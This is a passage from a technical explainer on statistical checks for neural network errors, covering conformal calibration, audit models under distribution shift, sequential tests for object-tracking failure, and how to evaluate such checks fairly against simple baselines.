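Kalita and Singh saw a similar problem when they chose a shift alarm's threshold on some kinds of damage and tested it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, was 0.94 with softmax confidence but 0.72 with the consistency score.

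The rule for choosing a threshold matters even without a distribution shift. With dropout sampling, Maganti used one threshold for all retina photographs, which sent 33% of pixels to a person for review and reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels by 27%. Sending the most uncertain quarter of each photograph instead reduced that error rate by 42%, using the same uncertainty values. However, this rule sends a quarter of the pixels for review even when all of them are correct. The test had only 20 photographs, and some figures in the preprint's text and tables are inconsistent.

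### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee, whatever the network or score. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the standard method for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the correct one. The same rule can limit false alarms. The user collects the scores of $n$ correct predictions, sorts them from smallest to largest, and sets the threshold at position

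$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest. If the next correct prediction comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the last five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

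This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This holds for independent cases from a single distribution, but not for the new camera in the example, because its scores are systematically higher.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children, a 5% false alarm rate could mean no false alarms for adults and a 50% rate for children. The guarantee doesn't limit false acceptances either, because the threshold is set using only correct predictions. Limiting false acceptances would require calibrating on wrong predictions.

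When the kind of shift is unknown, Zhou and colleagues use a small labeled sample from the new conditions. They split the sample in two and train an "audit" model on the first part to predict whether the old classifier is right. The audit model's inputs can include the image, the classifier's confidence, disagreement within an ensemble, and distance from the training data. Round-trip error could be another input, though they don't propose this.

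The method uses the second part of the sample to calibrate the result. Suppose a two-class classifier chooses the first class, and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this choice is right. The method assigns the classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then applies conformal calibration. The guarantee now holds for the new conditions because the calibration cases come from them.

The audit model predicts errors directly, so a harmless shift doesn't have to cause alarms. But someone has to label new cases, and label another sample if the data shifts again. Calibration also needs at least 19 scores for $\alpha = 0.05$, because with fewer, the threshold's position would be past the end of the sorted list.

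Kalita and Singh use conformal calibration to find a margin above which the six small changes are unlikely to alter the predicted class. The user can calibrate this margin on unlabeled images from the new conditions, and checking an image then takes one pass. The method guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. When they calibrated the margin on clean images and applied it to damaged ones, no certified prediction changed, but fewer than 1% of the images qualified.

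### Controlling false alarms over time

A check run on every frame of a video at 30 frames per second, with a 5% false alarm rate per frame, would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, instead limit the chance of any false alarm over a whole video.

Their test accumulates evidence of failure. In each frame, it measures tracking quality $M_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares it with a minimum acceptable quality $\epsilon$. The evidence starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes by

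$$X_t = X_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t(\epsilon - M_t)\right].$$

The weight $\lambda_t$, which depends only on earlier frames, controls how much the current frame counts. The evidence $X_t$ grows when quality is low and shrinks or stays the same when it is high. The test raises an alarm when $X_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the expected quality never falls below $\epsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the video is.

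For example, let $\alpha = 0.1$, so the alarm level is 10, and let $\epsilon = 0.55$ and the weight be a constant 0.9. If the tracker loses its object and the quality drops to 0.15, each frame multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 1.36. Starting from 1, the evidence reaches 8.6 after seven frames and 11.7 after eight, which triggers the alarm.

Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on videos from four collections. When they measured quality by comparing the tracker's box with the true one, false alarms stayed within the 10% limit for every combination of tracker and collection. The average delay before a correct alarm ranged from about one to six seconds.

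True bounding boxes aren't available in normal use, so the paper also tests quality measures based on the tracker's own confidence. In a video of a sheep, one of these measures stayed high after the tracker had drifted off the animal, and the test never raised an alarm. The guarantee covers only the chosen quality measure, which may not reflect whether the tracker is following the right object.

A forward-backward error could serve as the quality measure if rescaled to between 0 and 1, but they didn't try this. The test doesn't assume exchangeability, so it allows conditions to change during a video. But if a harmless change raised every forward-backward error, the measured quality could fall below $\epsilon$ and trigger an alarm even though the tracking was still correct.

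### How to test a check

A sound evaluation labels each case by its true error rather than by the dataset it came from. The error measure and tolerance have to suit the application, so that small but important hallucinations count as errors.

The results should include the error rate among the predictions that remain after the check rejects a given share. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. Each method rejects the 200 predictions it rates as most suspicious.

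| Method | Wrong predictions rejected | Error rate among the 800 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20 | 10% |
| Single-pass baseline | 60 | 5% |
| Round-trip check | 64 | 4.5% |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 0% |

The round-trip check looks useful compared with random choice, but it catches only four more errors than a method that needs almost no computation. For a classifier, this baseline should be softmax confidence. For image restoration, it could be $d_x$ without further cycles, which ranked the salt-and-pepper photographs perfectly in the deblurring test. The evaluation should also test the check and the baseline together, because they may catch different errors.

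The test data should include kinds of shift that were not used to train the detector or choose its threshold. The gain that Kalita and Singh found on noisy images almost disappeared under this condition. The threshold should be fixed before the test, and false alarms and missed errors should be reported separately for each shift. In Kalita and Singh's study, the overall AUROC on CIFAR-10-C did not show either the advantage on noise or the disadvantage on blur.
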